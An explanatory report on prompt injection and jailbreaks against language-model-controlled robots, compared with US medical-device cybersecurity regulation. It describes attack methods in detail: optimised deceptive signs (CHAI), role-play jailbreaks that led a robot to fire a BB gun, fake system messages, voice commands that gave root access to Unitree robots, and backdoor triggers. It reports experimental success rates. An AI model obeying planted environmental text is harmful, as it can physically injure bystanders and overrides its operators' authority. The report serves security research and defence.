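# Prompt injection in robots that can injure people: lessons from medical-device cybersecurity

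## Robots run by language models, and how medical devices are regulated

A growing number of robots use a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, to turn a request in ordinary words into a sequence of movements. The model also takes in writing and speech from the robot's surroundings, and it can treat those words as instructions. Prompt injection means getting a model to follow instructions from a source that has no authority to give them. A robot that follows such instructions can injure someone with its arm or wheels.

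Makers of medical devices have faced a related problem for more than a decade. Insulin pumps and pacemakers contain software and radio links, so an intruder could in principle harm a patient without touching the patient or the device. US regulators have responded with rules on what a maker must do before and after a device goes on sale. What the makers of language-model robots can learn from this experience depends partly on how the robots work and partly on what the medical rules require.

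### From camera to motor

A robot run by a language model is an embodied agent, an AI system that perceives the physical world and acts in it through a machine. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (Huang, Karthick V B and colleagues, 2026) divides such a robot into a planning module, a translation module that turns the plan into commands the hardware can execute, and an execution module of motors and grippers. A feedback loop returns the outcome of each action to the planning module, which can correct the plan.

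The chain begins with cameras and microphones that record the surroundings, and encoders in the joints that record the robot's posture. A language model cannot process these signals directly because it works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words represented as lists of numbers. Speech-recognition software can transcribe sound into text, and some models instead take audio that has been converted into similar lists of numbers. An encoder network typically cuts each camera frame into small patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers of the same kind.

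This conversion matters for security because it puts the maker's standing instructions, the user's request, the view of a corridor and any writing on its walls into a single sequence of numbers. Developers can mark where each part came from and train the model to follow instructions only from certain sources. This training makes the right behaviour more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

The planner is the language model, or vision-language model (one that accepts images as well as text), that turns a task and observations into a sequence of robot actions. It does not usually drive the motors. In one common design, the planner picks from a skill library, a fixed set of functions such as "go to a place" or "close the gripper" that engineers prepared beforehand. In another, it passes a short text instruction to a vision-language-action model, which maps camera images and the instruction directly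 to robot movements.

*Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) represents a vision-language-action model as π(Aₜ | oₜ), the probability of a "chunk" of upcoming actions Aₜ given the input oₜ at time t. The input consists of camera images, the language instruction and the robot's joint state, so the instruction helps determine the robot's movement each time the model computes a new chunk.

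How the parts of a robot's control system connect affects what a safeguard can inspect. Some systems use a single network to turn images into actions. In others, a slow vision-language model sends a fast action module a list of numbers that people can't readily interpret. Helix, from the robot company Figure, works this way, and its fast module runs at 200 cycles a second, according to *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026). Hierarchical systems pass along something a person can read, such as a sentence that names the next subtask. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) points out that a separate plan gives engineers a natural place to check it before it has any physical effect. A single network may not have a point where engineers can make this check.

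At the end of the chain, a motor controller turns target positions into electrical currents many times a second, and it may cap speed or force. Industrial robots also have an emergency stop, a button or sensor circuit that halts the machine whatever the planning software is doing. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a different kind of stop, triggered by the model itself. A planner from Google DeepMind detects when someone comes too close and calls a function that stops the robot safely. This is useful against accidents, but it relies on the same model that an attacker may have misled.

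### One command, step by step

Suppose a nurse tells a hospital robot to bring the tray to room 12. The microphone picks up the sentence, software turns it into tokens, and the planner receives it together with the standing instructions, a camera view and perhaps notes from earlier jobs. The planner may look up room 12 in a hospital database. It then produces a plan, such as finding the tray, grasping it, driving to room 12, confirming the room number and setting the tray down. Each step goes to a skill or to a vision-language-action model, which produces targets that the motor controller uses to move the wheels and arm. The cameras record the result and the cycle repeats.

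Liu and colleagues write this cycle, in slightly simplified form, as

(u, m, o) → s → h → p → a → r → x

where u is the nurse's request, m is memory and retrieved information, and o is what the sensors record. From these the system builds a structured description of the world (s), an internal reasoning state (h), a plan (p) and an executable action (a). The action changes the state of the robot (r) and then of the physical surroundings (x), which the sensors record in the next round. An early error can thus come back as a new observation and grow.

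Even on this short errand, outside text can reach the robot in several ways. Its microphone picks up both the nurse, who has the authority to give orders, and passing visitors, who don't. The database entry for room 12 may have a free-text field that somebody else filled in. Notes that the robot saved last week may include a sentence from a poster. If a second robot hands over the tray, its message is another source of text. The robot may also have to read the sign on the door to confirm that it has reached room 12, so it can read every other sign in the corridor. Liu and colleagues stress that, with signs, the camera and the text recognition may both work perfectly. The fault is that the robot treats part of the scene as a command.

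Makers cannot simply turn off a robot's ability to read, because customers want it. In April 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) gave its planner the ability to read gauges and sight glasses, a use it discovered while working with the robot maker Boston Dynamics. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes the July successor, which can also read digital displays. Developers can stream video, audio and text into that model, and it can call Google Search, so web pages are another possible source of stray instructions.

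A dangerous command can be worded harmlessly. Huang and colleagues give the example of "move forward", which may be safe in open space and catastrophic near a cliff or a person. A filter that looks for violent or forbidden language would let this command through.

### Robots and models in use in 2026

Google DeepMind's July release divides the work between two models. Gemini Robotics ER 2 is the planner, and Gemini Robotics 2 is the vision-language-action model that produces the movements. Parada reports that the second model can control the whole body of Apollo 2, a humanoid from Apptronik, as well as the two-armed Franka Duo. The planner handles tasks that last several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions. Any developer can use the planner, but only early-access partners can use the movement model. In a demonstration by Hansen and Xu, the planner directs Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged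 robot, to fetch a snack after a conversational request.

Other teams build on models such as NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7 and Physical Intelligence's π series. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026), a report on an entry to a simulated housework contest, says that π0.5 is still widely used as a starting point more than a year after its release. The team behind the entry gave 14 of the 100 tasks to an agent based on GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose OpenAI model, because the agent could solve some tasks that the team's trained robot model could not. General-purpose models can now issue robot actions directly, although *An Unexpected Robot Policy* reports that their reliability varies from task to task.

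Hospitals already have mobile robots with arms. Diligent Robotics told The Robot Report that it began rolling out its delivery robot Moxi 2.0 in August 2026, after five years of operation in more than 25 US hospitals (*Five years of operation shape Diligent Robotics rollout of Moxi 2.0*, 2026). Children's Hospital Los Angeles counts more than 40,000 Moxi deliveries. AWS, the Amazon cloud business that supplies Diligent, refers to Moxi's vision-language-action model, but this does not establish that Moxi takes free-form spoken orders. The errand to room 12 is an illustration and does not describe how Moxi works.

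### How a medical device reaches the US market

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Broadly, a product is a device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, or to affect the structure or function of the body. A surgical robot is a device, but a robot that only carries trays ordinarily is not, even in a hospital. The device rules therefore don't legally apply to most robots run by language models, but the makers of those robots can still learn from them.

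FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. Most of the lowest class, which includes elastic bandages, can go on sale without prior review. For the rest there are three main routes:

- **510(k) clearance**, which takes its name from a section of the Act. The maker shows that the device is substantially equivalent to one already lawfully on the market, the "predicate". The two must have the same intended use, and any differences in technology must not raise new kinds of safety question. Most devices of moderate risk take this route.
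- **De Novo classification**, for a new kind of device of low or moderate risk that has no predicate. If FDA grants the request it creates a new category, and later makers can cite the device as their own predicate.
- **Pre-market approval**, for the highest class, which includes implantable defibrillators. The maker must supply scientific evidence, usually from clinical trials, that gives reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness.

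A device maker's duties continue after the sale. It must run a quality management system, investigate complaints, and report deaths and serious injuries that its device may have caused. It must also tell FDA about certain corrections and removals of products already in use.

Two conventions from general computer security help organise the steady work of handling software flaws. A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number is a public identifier for one specific flaw, made up of the year and a serial number, so that a maker, a hospital and a researcher can be sure they mean the same flaw. A severity score rates the flaw from 0 to 10, usually under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. The score is higher if an attacker can work remotely, needs no password, or can alter data and shut the system down; 9.0 and above counts as critical. The score measures technical severity, not the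 probability of an attack, and does not by itself show how badly a patient could be hurt.

A flaw in a widely used component can affect many products. FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) cites URGENT/11 and SweynTooth, two sets of flaws in third-party components that raised safety concerns across a broad range of devices. Robots built on the same base model, such as π0.5, could plausibly share its weaknesses.

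### The cybersecurity rules, and which of them bind

FDA's cybersecurity policy began as advice, and Congress added a statute eight years later. FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2025) and the 2026 guidance give the main dates:

- **2014:** FDA issues its first final guidance on cybersecurity in pre-market submissions.
- **2016:** A companion guidance covers devices already on the market.
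- **29 December 2022:** Section 524B of the Act, "Ensuring Cybersecurity of Devices", becomes law as part of a larger package.
- **27 September 2023:** FDA issues a new version of the pre-market guidance.
- **27 June 2025:** A further version adds a section on how to comply with section 524B, following a draft of March 2024.
- **3 February 2026:** The current version replaces that of June 2025.

Section 524B is a law that requires anyone applying to market a "cyber device" (through the three routes above or two less common ones) to submit whatever information FDA requires to ensure that the device meets the statute's cybersecurity requirements. The applicant must submit a plan to monitor and address flaws after sale, including a procedure for coordinated disclosure (private reporting to the maker, then a fix or mitigation, then publication). It must also maintain processes that give reasonable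 assurance of security, make updates and patches available, and supply a software bill of materials, which lists the product's software components. According to the text on FindLaw, the government can also add requirements by regulation and exempt types of device.

Makers must also follow regulations, including a revised quality management rule that took effect on 2 February 2026, one day before the current guidance. The rule makes the international standard ISO 13485 part of US requirements.

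The guidance documents are not binding. FDA says that "should" in its guidance means something is recommended, and that a maker may take another approach if it satisfies the statutes and regulations. But FDA staff decide whether an application is good enough, so a maker who departs from the guidance has to persuade them. Much of the detail that robot makers might want to borrow, such as how to model threats or what to test, is in these non-binding documents.

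The statute defines a cyber device as one that includes software the applicant validated, installed or authorised, can connect to the internet, and has technological characteristics that could be vulnerable to cybersecurity threats. FDA reads the internet condition broadly. A USB port is enough, even if the maker never meant the device to go online, because someone could connect it. FDA also prefers "threat surface" to "attack surface", because a cyber threat can put a device at risk without being an attack. A surgical robot with a language-model planner and a Wi-Fi connection would very probably meet the definition. The tray-carrying robot has the same kinds of parts, but its maker does not have to submit any of this paperwork to FDA.

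## What counts as prompt injection in a robot

Researchers and journalists often use "prompt injection", "jailbreak" and "hack" for the same event. A robot maker needs to tell the three apart, because a fix for one may not stop another.

### Information and orders

Suppose someone tapes up a note beside the door of room 12, ordering delivery robots to leave their trays on the floor. If a robot complies, this is prompt injection, because the robot has taken an instruction from a source it should have used at most for information.

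*Beyond Instruction Override* (2026), which presents test cases for AI agents, bases its definition of prompt injection on a source's authority over a particular decision. That authority can come from the role of whoever controls the source, the surrounding context and the user's task. A case counts as indirect injection when an attacker controls content that the agent encounters during a legitimate task, the source has no authority over the decision, and accepting the content would lead to a harmful outcome that the testers defined beforehand.

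The same sentence can therefore be an injection in one task and not in another. Suppose a buyer falsely claims that goods arrived damaged. If the user named another source for deciding whether the goods were damaged, an agent that approves a refund on the buyer's word has given the buyer too much authority. If the user only asked for the buyer's reason, an agent that reports the false claim has done its job.

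Security engineers have long called this pattern a "confused deputy", meaning a program that uses its authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) applies the term to indirect injection, in which the attacker supplies the text and the agent acts on it with the user's authority. For example, a delivery robot may well be able to open locked ward doors that a visitor can't.

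Text can be a prompt injection without looking like an order to the robot. *SoK* (2026), a catalogue of injection types, lists instructions that address a human reader and never mention AI, but that a model acts on anyway. *Conflux* (2026) goes further and includes any input that causes a model to let data determine a tool, a recipient or a step of the plan. On that reading, a false "out of service" label on a lift is an injection if it makes the robot take another corridor, even though the label contains no command.

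### Direct and environmental injection

*When Prompts Control Robots* (Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi, 2026) distinguishes direct from indirect prompt injection. In direct injection, the attacker alters the task text before it reaches the robot, for example through a compromised task queue or a corrupted message between programs. In indirect injection, the attacker leaves the task text intact and places other text where the robot will perceive it, such as a notice on a counter or a label on an appliance. Indirect injection that reaches a robot through its sensors is called environmental injection.

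The two channels need different protection. A hospital can require a password for its task queue and log every change, but a password can't stop someone from posting text on a wall where the robot can read it.

Nagaraja and colleagues tested five styles of text on simulated kitchen robots, through both channels: a bare order, an imitation system message, an order presented as a safety notice, a false reason for redirecting the existing task, and text in the format of the robot's own action commands. The simulated robots had no text recognition, so the researchers added the "sign" to the list of observations as text. The experiment therefore tests whether the model obeys the text once it receives it, but not whether a real camera would read it correctly.

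Prompt injection can also arrive through speech. At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, the team BT6 changed the behaviour of a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, using only what its standard camera and microphone picked up. Antipov (2026) reports in *Взлом? Не, просто поговорили — и робопес Unitree напал на человека* that the team sorts the failures into three classes. In one, a stray instruction makes the robot move against its task or its safety requirements. In another, context created by the attacker replaces the operator as the source of commands. In the third, the robot ignores, postpones or reinterprets later commands because of something it took in earlier, which would be especially dangerous if the later command were an order to stop.

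A less visible channel is the text that a robot's own software writes to describe its surroundings, such as an entry recording that a drawer is empty. *Breaking Planner Integrity Boundary* (2026) studies attacks on this state text and separates them from ordinary indirect injection. A command copied from a web attack may not fit the format of this text, and it may fail later checks on whether the robot can carry out the step. A false but well-formed entry may avoid both problems. Such an entry counts as prompt injection if an attacker wrote it, but not if a faulty sensor produced it, even though the robot may make exactly the same movement in both cases.

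Definitions of "direct prompt injection" vary. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) uses the term only when an authenticated user tells an agent to put the user's wishes above the developer's rules, which is close to what most people call a jailbreak. In this report, direct injection means that somebody without authority has changed the task text.

### Four other kinds of attack

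| Attack | Who attacks | Channel | What would fix it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Someone with no authority over the decision | Altered task text, or words the robot sees, hears or otherwise senses | Limits on what each source may influence |
| Jailbreak | Usually the robot's user | The ordinary command channel | Training that holds up under pressure, and limits on movement that no conversation can lift |
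| Backdoor | Someone who can alter the training data or the model file | A trigger that the attacker chose in advance | A clean model, and control over where data and models come from |
| Adversarial image patch | Someone who can put a pattern in front of the camera | An image without readable words | A sturdier vision model, or a second kind of sensor |
| Conventional exploit | Someone who can reach a network, radio link or port | A flaw in ordinary software | A corrected program |

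Most early work on attacking language-model robots concerned jailbreaks. In *BADROBOT*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) assumed an attacker who can only talk to the robot, as an ordinary user would. They found that jailbreaks written for chatbots mostly failed. Some conflicted with the standing instructions that made the model a robot assistant, while others made the robot talk menacingly but not move. The researchers therefore wrote 277 requests for harmful physical actions and developed three ways to get the model to act on them.

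One attack gave the model a villain's part to play. Another exploited the mismatch between the model's words and its actions, since a model could refuse in words and still output the command that moved the arm. The third rephrased a forbidden act as an innocent-looking physical step, so the model did not recognise the consequence. The attacks worked on a real robotic arm as well as in simulators.

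RoboPAIR, also from 2024, automated the search for a jailbreak. Choi explains in *It's Surprisingly Easy to Jailbreak LLM-Driven Robots* that one language model writes a prompt, examines the target's reply and revises the prompt until the target complies. A second model judges whether the robot could physically carry out the result. The researchers also gave the attacking model a description of the robot's programming interface, so that its prompts would produce code the robot could run. RoboPAIR succeeded against a Go2, a wheeled Jackal robot and a simulated self-driving system, each time through the channel a legitimate user would use.

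Jailbreak and injection can overlap, because one term concerns the outcome and the other the source. Zhang and colleagues define a robot as jailbroken when some malicious input makes

S(words) × S(actions) = 0

where each S is 1 if that output is safe and 0 if it is not. (The notation here is slightly simplified.) The formula takes no account of who supplied the input, and the input may include camera images and sensor data. A sign that leads a robot to hit someone would count as a jailbreak under this definition and as an injection under the authority definition. *The Shawshank Redemption of Embodied AI* (2025) in fact calls instructions written on a wall "indirect environmental jailbreaks". But a note that sends the tray to the wrong room is an injection without a jailbreak, since no safety rule forbids carrying trays.

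The distinction is still useful for testing. *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026), which examines general-purpose coding agents that control robots, has separate tests for a user who deliberately asks for harm and for a third party who plants instructions in an email. Verifying who sent a command helps against the third party but not against the user.

**Backdoors.** An attacker plants a backdoor by tampering with a model before it is deployed, for instance by adding training examples that pair a certain object or phrase with a harmful movement. The robot then behaves normally until the trigger appears. Because a trigger can be a phrase on a sign, a backdoor attack may look just like environmental injection. To help distinguish the two, an investigator could show the same sign to a clean copy of the model. An injection will often work on the clean copy too, because it relies on the model's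 general habit of following instructions, but a backdoor trigger should have no special effect there.

An **adversarial image patch** is a computed pattern, often meaningless to a person, that pushes a vision model towards a wrong output, such as failing to detect a pedestrian. It contains no instruction, so better separation of orders from information would not stop it. Some attacks share features of both patches and prompt injection. CHAI, developed in a project led by UC Santa Cruz researchers, uses signs with readable but deceptive instructions. According to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *Prompt Injection Via Road Signs* (2026), it also searches systematically through possible wordings, much as a patch designer searches through pixels. UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text can hijack AI-enabled robots* (2026) classes CHAI as environmental indirect prompt injection, and CHAI also meets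 the authority definition because it depends on words that the robot treats as instructions.

A demonstration in Taiwan is harder to classify. Researchers from the security company VicOne had trained a robot dog to take a fighting stance when it saw a picture of a boxer and to make a heart gesture when it saw a smiling woman. iThome's *【臺灣資安大會直擊】當Physical AI走進現實，一張傳單就可讓機器人出拳攻擊* reports that they then held a conference flyer with enlarged words about combat in front of the woman's picture, and the dog threw a punch. The model may have followed the words as an instruction, or it may have classified the whole scene as more like the boxer. Repeating the test with combat words that give no order would help distinguish these explanations.

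**Conventional exploits** need no language model. One flaw in Unitree robots, described in NVD's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), let an attacker run system commands by hiding them in the Wi-Fi settings. Engineers call this "command injection". As in prompt injection, the system treats data as a command. A programmer can fix the Wi-Fi flaw by making the software handle a Wi-Fi name strictly as data, but a language model has no equally strict barrier between data and commands.

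### Three demonstrations

In a late-2025 video by the YouTube channel InsideAI, a humanoid robot operated by ChatGPT shoots the presenter, Jason Howell, in the chest with a BB gun. The robot's body appears to be a Unitree G1. PC Gamer's *YouTube channel discovers a good use case for AI-powered robots* gives the exchange in full. Howell invited the robot to shoot him, and it declined, citing its safety features. He pressed it several times, and it still refused. Then he asked it to play the part of a robot that wanted to shoot him, and it fired at once.

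This was a jailbreak, because Howell was the robot's user and spoke to it in the ordinary way. If the request had come from a television, it would also have been an injection. Zhang and colleagues had used the same kind of role-play the year before. The video is weak evidence of what a robot would do unaided, because a human helped send the commands.

In December 2025, three researchers from the security firm Darknavy presented an attack on Unitree's humanoids at the Chaos Communication Congress in Hamburg. heise online's *39C3* explains that the G1 uses ChatGPT to turn spoken commands into actions. Qu, Xu and Xiao report in *Skynet Starter Kit* that one spoken or typed sentence was enough to make the onboard agent run commands as "root", the account with full rights over the computer. Combined with a flaw in Unitree's cloud service, this gave them a way to reach any Unitree robot connected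 to the internet.

Qu and colleagues call the step both a prompt injection and a jailbreak. Which term fits depends on who is speaking and what that person is allowed to decide. A guest might well have permission to ask the robot to wave but has no authority over its operating system, so the guest's sentence would be an injection. An owner who used the same sentence to get around the maker's restrictions would be jailbreaking the robot.

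The attack also worked only because the agent could run commands as root, which is an ordinary design fault. Engineers can remove that privilege without solving prompt injection, and the sentence would then no longer give an attacker control of the computer. In another part of the talk, a robot punched a test dummy when it heard a codeword. According to heise online, the researchers had altered the robot's firmware beforehand. The codeword was thus closer to a backdoor trigger than to an injection, though they planted it in the firmware and not through training.

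Qu and Xu also took part in the 2025 GEEKCon competition in Shanghai, where a hijacked Unitree humanoid knocked a mannequin to the ground. Fanatical Futurist's *Cascading Chinese cyber attack uses a single voice command to corrupt* (2025) reports that the researchers used speech to exploit a flaw in the robot's built-in agent and took full control. That robot then infected a second one, which was offline, over a short-range wireless link in less than three minutes. The researchers then sent the command that led to the blow.

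Only the spoken step looks like prompt injection. The spread between robots was a conventional exploit, and the blow followed an order from people who already controlled the machine. *Robots Can Be Hacked in Minutes, Chinese Cybersecurity Experts Warn* (Qiao, 2025) quotes the third member of the team, who explains that in such attacks the hacker takes control remotely and then bypasses the official controller to drive the motors directly. If the team used that method in Shanghai, the language model was not involved in the punch. A planner that ignored every stranger's voice would have blocked the spoken step but left the wireless link open.

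### A genuine warning sign

Now suppose a cleaner has mopped the corridor outside room 12 and put up a sign that reads "Wet floor, stop". The robot should stop or take another route, since a heavy machine that skids can hurt someone. But the sign is text from the environment, worded as an order, and its author is not the robot's user.

A wet-floor sign that stops a hospital robot is prompt injection if a prankster moved it to a dry corridor, but not if a cleaner put it out, because the hospital allows cleaners to close a corridor to everyone, including robots. The robot's camera may record the same image in both cases. *Beyond Instruction Override* acknowledges that an agent may be unable to verify such context when it has to decide, and its test cases avoid the problem by stating in the user's request which source is authoritative. In a hospital, a nurse who wants a tray delivered won't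 list every sign the robot should obey.

A robot that ignored all text in its environment would be safe from the prankster, but it could not check the sign on room 12 and would drive across the wet floor. A softer rule would let the robot use text as information but never follow it as an instruction. This does not work for the wet-floor sign, which is both a warning that the floor is wet and an instruction to avoid it.

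A defence against prompt injection may stop working when the developer tells the model to follow the text being guarded against. *Semantic Overlays* (2026) tests a defence that marks parts of a model's input as data so that the model doesn't treat them as instructions. When the developer's prompt said to follow the steps in a document, the model followed them, including the planted ones. When the prompt also ruled out a specific output that the steps would produce, the results were erratic, with six nearly identical versions of one test splitting four to two. A robot told to obey posted signs but never to enter the kitchen could face the same kind of conflict.

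*CounterSteer* (2026) proposes a defence with a similar limit. It suppresses a pattern of activity inside the model that appears when the model treats planted text as authoritative. If the legitimate context already includes an instruction to follow the document, the pattern is weak or absent, so the defence has little to suppress. If a robot has been instructed to follow signs, the defence could miss a forged sign for the same reason.

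A more promising approach is to decide in advance which choices a sign may affect. A hospital could allow any sign to slow its robot down or reroute it, but not to make it speed up, unlock a door or move its arm closer to a person. The robot would then follow the cleaner's warning without having to know who wrote it. A prankster could still strand the robot with a false stop sign, which matters if it is carrying urgent medicine.

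*Conflux* applies a related principle to software agents. Its defence tracks whose input influenced a proposed action, including input that only affected which step came next. It treats an injection like any other way of gaining unauthorised influence, rather than trying to recognise injections. A robot using this defence would have to identify who wrote the text its camera reads, but a sign in a public corridor rarely carries reliable proof of its author.

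## How often injected instructions move robots in experiments

Researchers usually measure an injection by its attack success rate, the share of attempts that produced the outcome they defined as success. Published rates for robots range from 0 to 100%. Part of this range reflects differences between models and attacks, but much of it comes from how success was defined. In some experiments, an attack succeeded if the planner named the wrong basket, while in others it succeeded only if a simulated robot finished the attacker's task.

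### Signs and notes in front of a camera

The most detailed results on signs come from *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025), which describes an attack that searches for effective wording. *CHAI* assumes that the attacker can put up a sign but can't touch the robot or its software. The attacker also knows the robot's task and standing instructions and can test signs on the same model beforehand.

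The search has two stages. First, a language model proposes short phrases, and a program pastes each phrase into sample images and records whether the target model gives the answer the attacker wants. The language model receives these results and proposes further phrases, until there is a list of about ten. A second program then varies the phrase together with the colours of the letters and background, and concentrates its trials on the combinations that work best. In slightly simplified notation, the search looks for the sign π that maximises

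Σᵢ 1[ f(p, g(Iᵢ, π)) = yᵢ ]

where Iᵢ is one of n sample images, g adds the sign to the image, p is the model's instructions, f is the model's answer and yᵢ is the answer the attacker wants. Each term is 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise, so dividing the sum by n gives the attack success rate. The attacker can't know exactly which picture the robot's camera will take, which is why the search looks for one sign that works on many images.

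Burbano and colleagues tested signs carrying injected instructions on three tasks. A drone had to choose a safe rooftop for an emergency landing, a self-driving system had to choose its next manoeuvre, and a tracking drone had to find a particular police car. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o and a smaller open model, InternVL2.5 8B. On images not used to design the signs, GPT-4o gave the attacker's intended answer 71% of the time in the landing task, 82% in driving and 91% in tracking. Without a sign, it gave that answer at most 2% of the time.

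The rates for InternVL were 52%, 51% and 67%, but this model often gave the answer the attacker wanted even with no sign in view. In the driving task it did so 33% of the time, so the sign added only about 18 percentage points.

The appearance of the sign mattered as well as its words. With GPT-4o in the landing task, phrases from the list succeeded 26% of the time in plain colours, and the full search raised this to 73%. Someone who tapes up a handwritten note would probably succeed less often than the main reported rates. The signs still worked under some changed conditions. GPT-4o's landing rate was 72% in simulated rain, and signs in Chinese, Spanish or a mixture of Spanish and English also changed the driving decision. In one scene with a genuine stop sign, adding the researchers' sign changed GPT-4o's recommendation from stopping to turning left.

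Success rates were much lower in an experiment with notes not tuned to a particular model. In *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) photographed a table beside a robot arm. The table held three coloured baskets, plastic fruit and vegetables, and either one of 20 printed notes or, as a control, a friendly greeting. The planner received the photograph and a command to put fruit in the blue basket. An attack succeeded if the plan named the item and basket specified in the note.

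GPT-4o followed the notes in 27.0% of trials, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash in 29.4% and Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-32B in 5.0%. The researchers scored only the written plans, and the arm never moved. The 5,670 trials used only 63 photographs and three versions of the command. Each model answered every combination ten times at a setting that keeps its answers nearly constant, so the repeats show how stable an answer is but provide little evidence of what would happen on a different table.

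Samarakoon and colleagues also read the short explanation that came with each plan. Planners that obeyed a note almost always mentioned it, but planners also mentioned notes while carrying on with the original task. A model's vulnerability therefore seems to depend on both how often it attends to text in the scene and how often it follows that text. The explanations are imperfect evidence of this because the required format put them after the planner's choice. Notes attributed to an authority and notes that ruled out the correct basket worked on all three models.

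*The Shawshank Redemption of Embodied AI* covers more dangerous instructions, such as harming people, breaking objects or damaging the robot itself. Its attack program mutates and recombines candidate instructions, has a language model rewrite them, tests them on a stand-in planner and scores the resulting plans for harm. It then chooses where to place the text, such as on a wall. Across 3,957 combinations of task and simulated scene, the attack worked on all six models tested, succeeding 75% of the time on Qwen3-VL and 59% on GPT-4o. An attack adapted from BADROBOT, the earlier work on jailbreaking robots, succeeded 30% of the time.

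The same program can produce text that makes a robot abandon legitimate work. Such text cut the rate of successful planning by 77% on Qwen3-VL and 57% on GPT-4o. The figures for harmful instructions may not apply to a robot that is already doing a task. The formal definition of that attack assumes the user has given the robot no instruction, so the robot has no other task when it reads text on a wall.

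### Labels, speech and range readings

In *RIPA*, Dorzhiev (2026) compared several injection channels on a simulated TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot, that had been told to drive to one zone. An attack succeeded if the robot drove to a different zone. Dorzhiev wrote three versions of the injected text: an open order to disregard the task, a fake system message, and an order wrapped in markers like those that separate instructions inside a model's input. Dorzhiev ran each version 100 times on each of five models.

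The robot drove to the wrong zone in every run with Llama-3.3-70B and with the much smaller Gemma-3n. Llama-3-8B and Qwen 2.5-7B never followed the open order but always followed the other two versions. Dorzhiev suggests that training taught these two models to resist familiar phrases about ignoring instructions, though the experiment did not test this.

DeepSeek-V4-Flash followed the three versions in 99%, 93% and 61% of runs. In an initial five-run test, it had appeared to follow the third version every time, and Dorzhiev cites this difference to argue for at least 100 runs per condition. But 15 of the 100 runs for that version ended because the model's online service responded too slowly, and the experiment counted these as failed attacks. The model followed the third version in about 72% of the 85 runs that finished.

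To test the camera channel, Dorzhiev generated five small images of text, and text-recognition software read all of them correctly. Tests with a real camera were only partly complete. The rates for the five models are therefore best read as evidence of how planners respond to text the robot has already recognised.

The audio test used a synthetic voice and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Speech-recognition software garbled the version with markers so badly that 92% of its words counted as errors, yet the robot still went to the wrong zone in 29 of 30 runs. It did so in all 30 runs for each of the other two versions. Dorzhiev made one recording of each version, transcribed it once and sent the same transcript to the planner in every run, so the runs did not test other voices, background noise or distance from the microphone.

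The last channel was lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. A program on the robot's internal network published false readings, and the robot's software turned them into a written description of nearby obstacles for the planner. In all 90 runs the robot turned or stopped as the attacker intended. Dorzhiev acknowledges that anyone with this access could have driven the wheels directly. The result mainly shows that the planner did not check the readings against anything else. In two of the three patterns the robot stopped because almost every direction appeared blocked, which is a sensible response if the description is true.

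### From a changed plan to a completed act

A planner can accept an injected instruction that the robot then fails to carry out. The object named in the instruction may not exist or may be out of reach, or the plan may leave out an earlier step, such as opening a door.

*Breaking Planner Integrity Boundary* measures this gap directly. Its attack alters a few existing entries in the robot's state text, for example by recording an object in the wrong place. The attack succeeds at the planning level if the planner adopts a goal the attacker chose in advance. It succeeds at the execution level only if the environment's final state matches that goal, so a random failure doesn't count.

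In three simulated environments, this attack improved on three others by up to 89.32% at the planning level and up to 43.69% at the execution level. These figures are the largest gains over the other attacks, not success rates. The success rates also differed clearly between planning and execution. A demonstration on a real robot supported the view that false entries must fit the robot's actual surroundings to affect what it does.

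Nagaraja and colleagues made a similar distinction with their simulated kitchen robots. They measured both the share of the attacker's actions that the planner attempted and the share that the simulator confirmed as complete. The attacker's goal was either to break a mug and an egg or to put a knife in a microwave, which takes four actions in the right order.

The injections caused robots to carry out unwanted actions and to complete less of their real work. In one test, robots that broke a mug they needed for the task could not finish it, even if they later returned to work. Text given to one robot could also influence the others, because a single request to the model contained every robot's observations. Making a separate request for each robot reduced the attacker's success but did not eliminate it.

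The experiment used GPT-4o-mini and ran each injection condition five times, which is enough to show that an attack can succeed but not to estimate how often. If an attack succeeds in all five runs, a standard 95% confidence interval for its success rate extends from about 48% to 100%. The simulator does not model fire or injury, so the danger of putting a knife in a microwave is an inference from the action.

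The CHAI project is one of the few to report how often a robot carried out an injected instruction. In a flight simulator, a drone choosing between two roofs always landed on the clear one. When researchers added a deceptive sign to the other roof, which was covered in debris, the drone landed there in 92% of flights. Every flight followed the same path, so the result is weaker evidence about drones approaching the building along other paths.

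### Tests on physical machines

Burbano and colleagues also printed their signs and tested them with a small robotic car. A second car blocked its way, so the correct command was to stop. GPT-4o output the command to proceed for 88% of photographs with a sign on the second car and 93% with a sign beside it, compared with 4% without a sign. For InternVL, the rates were 54% and 42%, compared with 17% without a sign. These rates count the models' commands in response to photographs from the car's camera, not collisions.

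In one case, GPT-4o described the obstacle and the risk of hitting something if the car moved forward, but then generated a command to proceed because the sign suggested this was safe. A better camera or obstacle recognition would not have fixed this error, because the model had already identified the hazard.

The most recent physical demonstration is BT6's attack on the Unitree Go2 at Black Hat in August 2026. Antipov reports that the robot ran on Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 and 2.0, Google DeepMind's planning models. In one test, phrases spoken nearby entered the planner's context and could lead it to choose more aggressive behaviour. The team compared the robot's actions before, during and after the phrases. In another test, a QR code carried an instruction, which a bystander could not have read without a phone, to find a person by the colour of their shoes, run up to them and jump.

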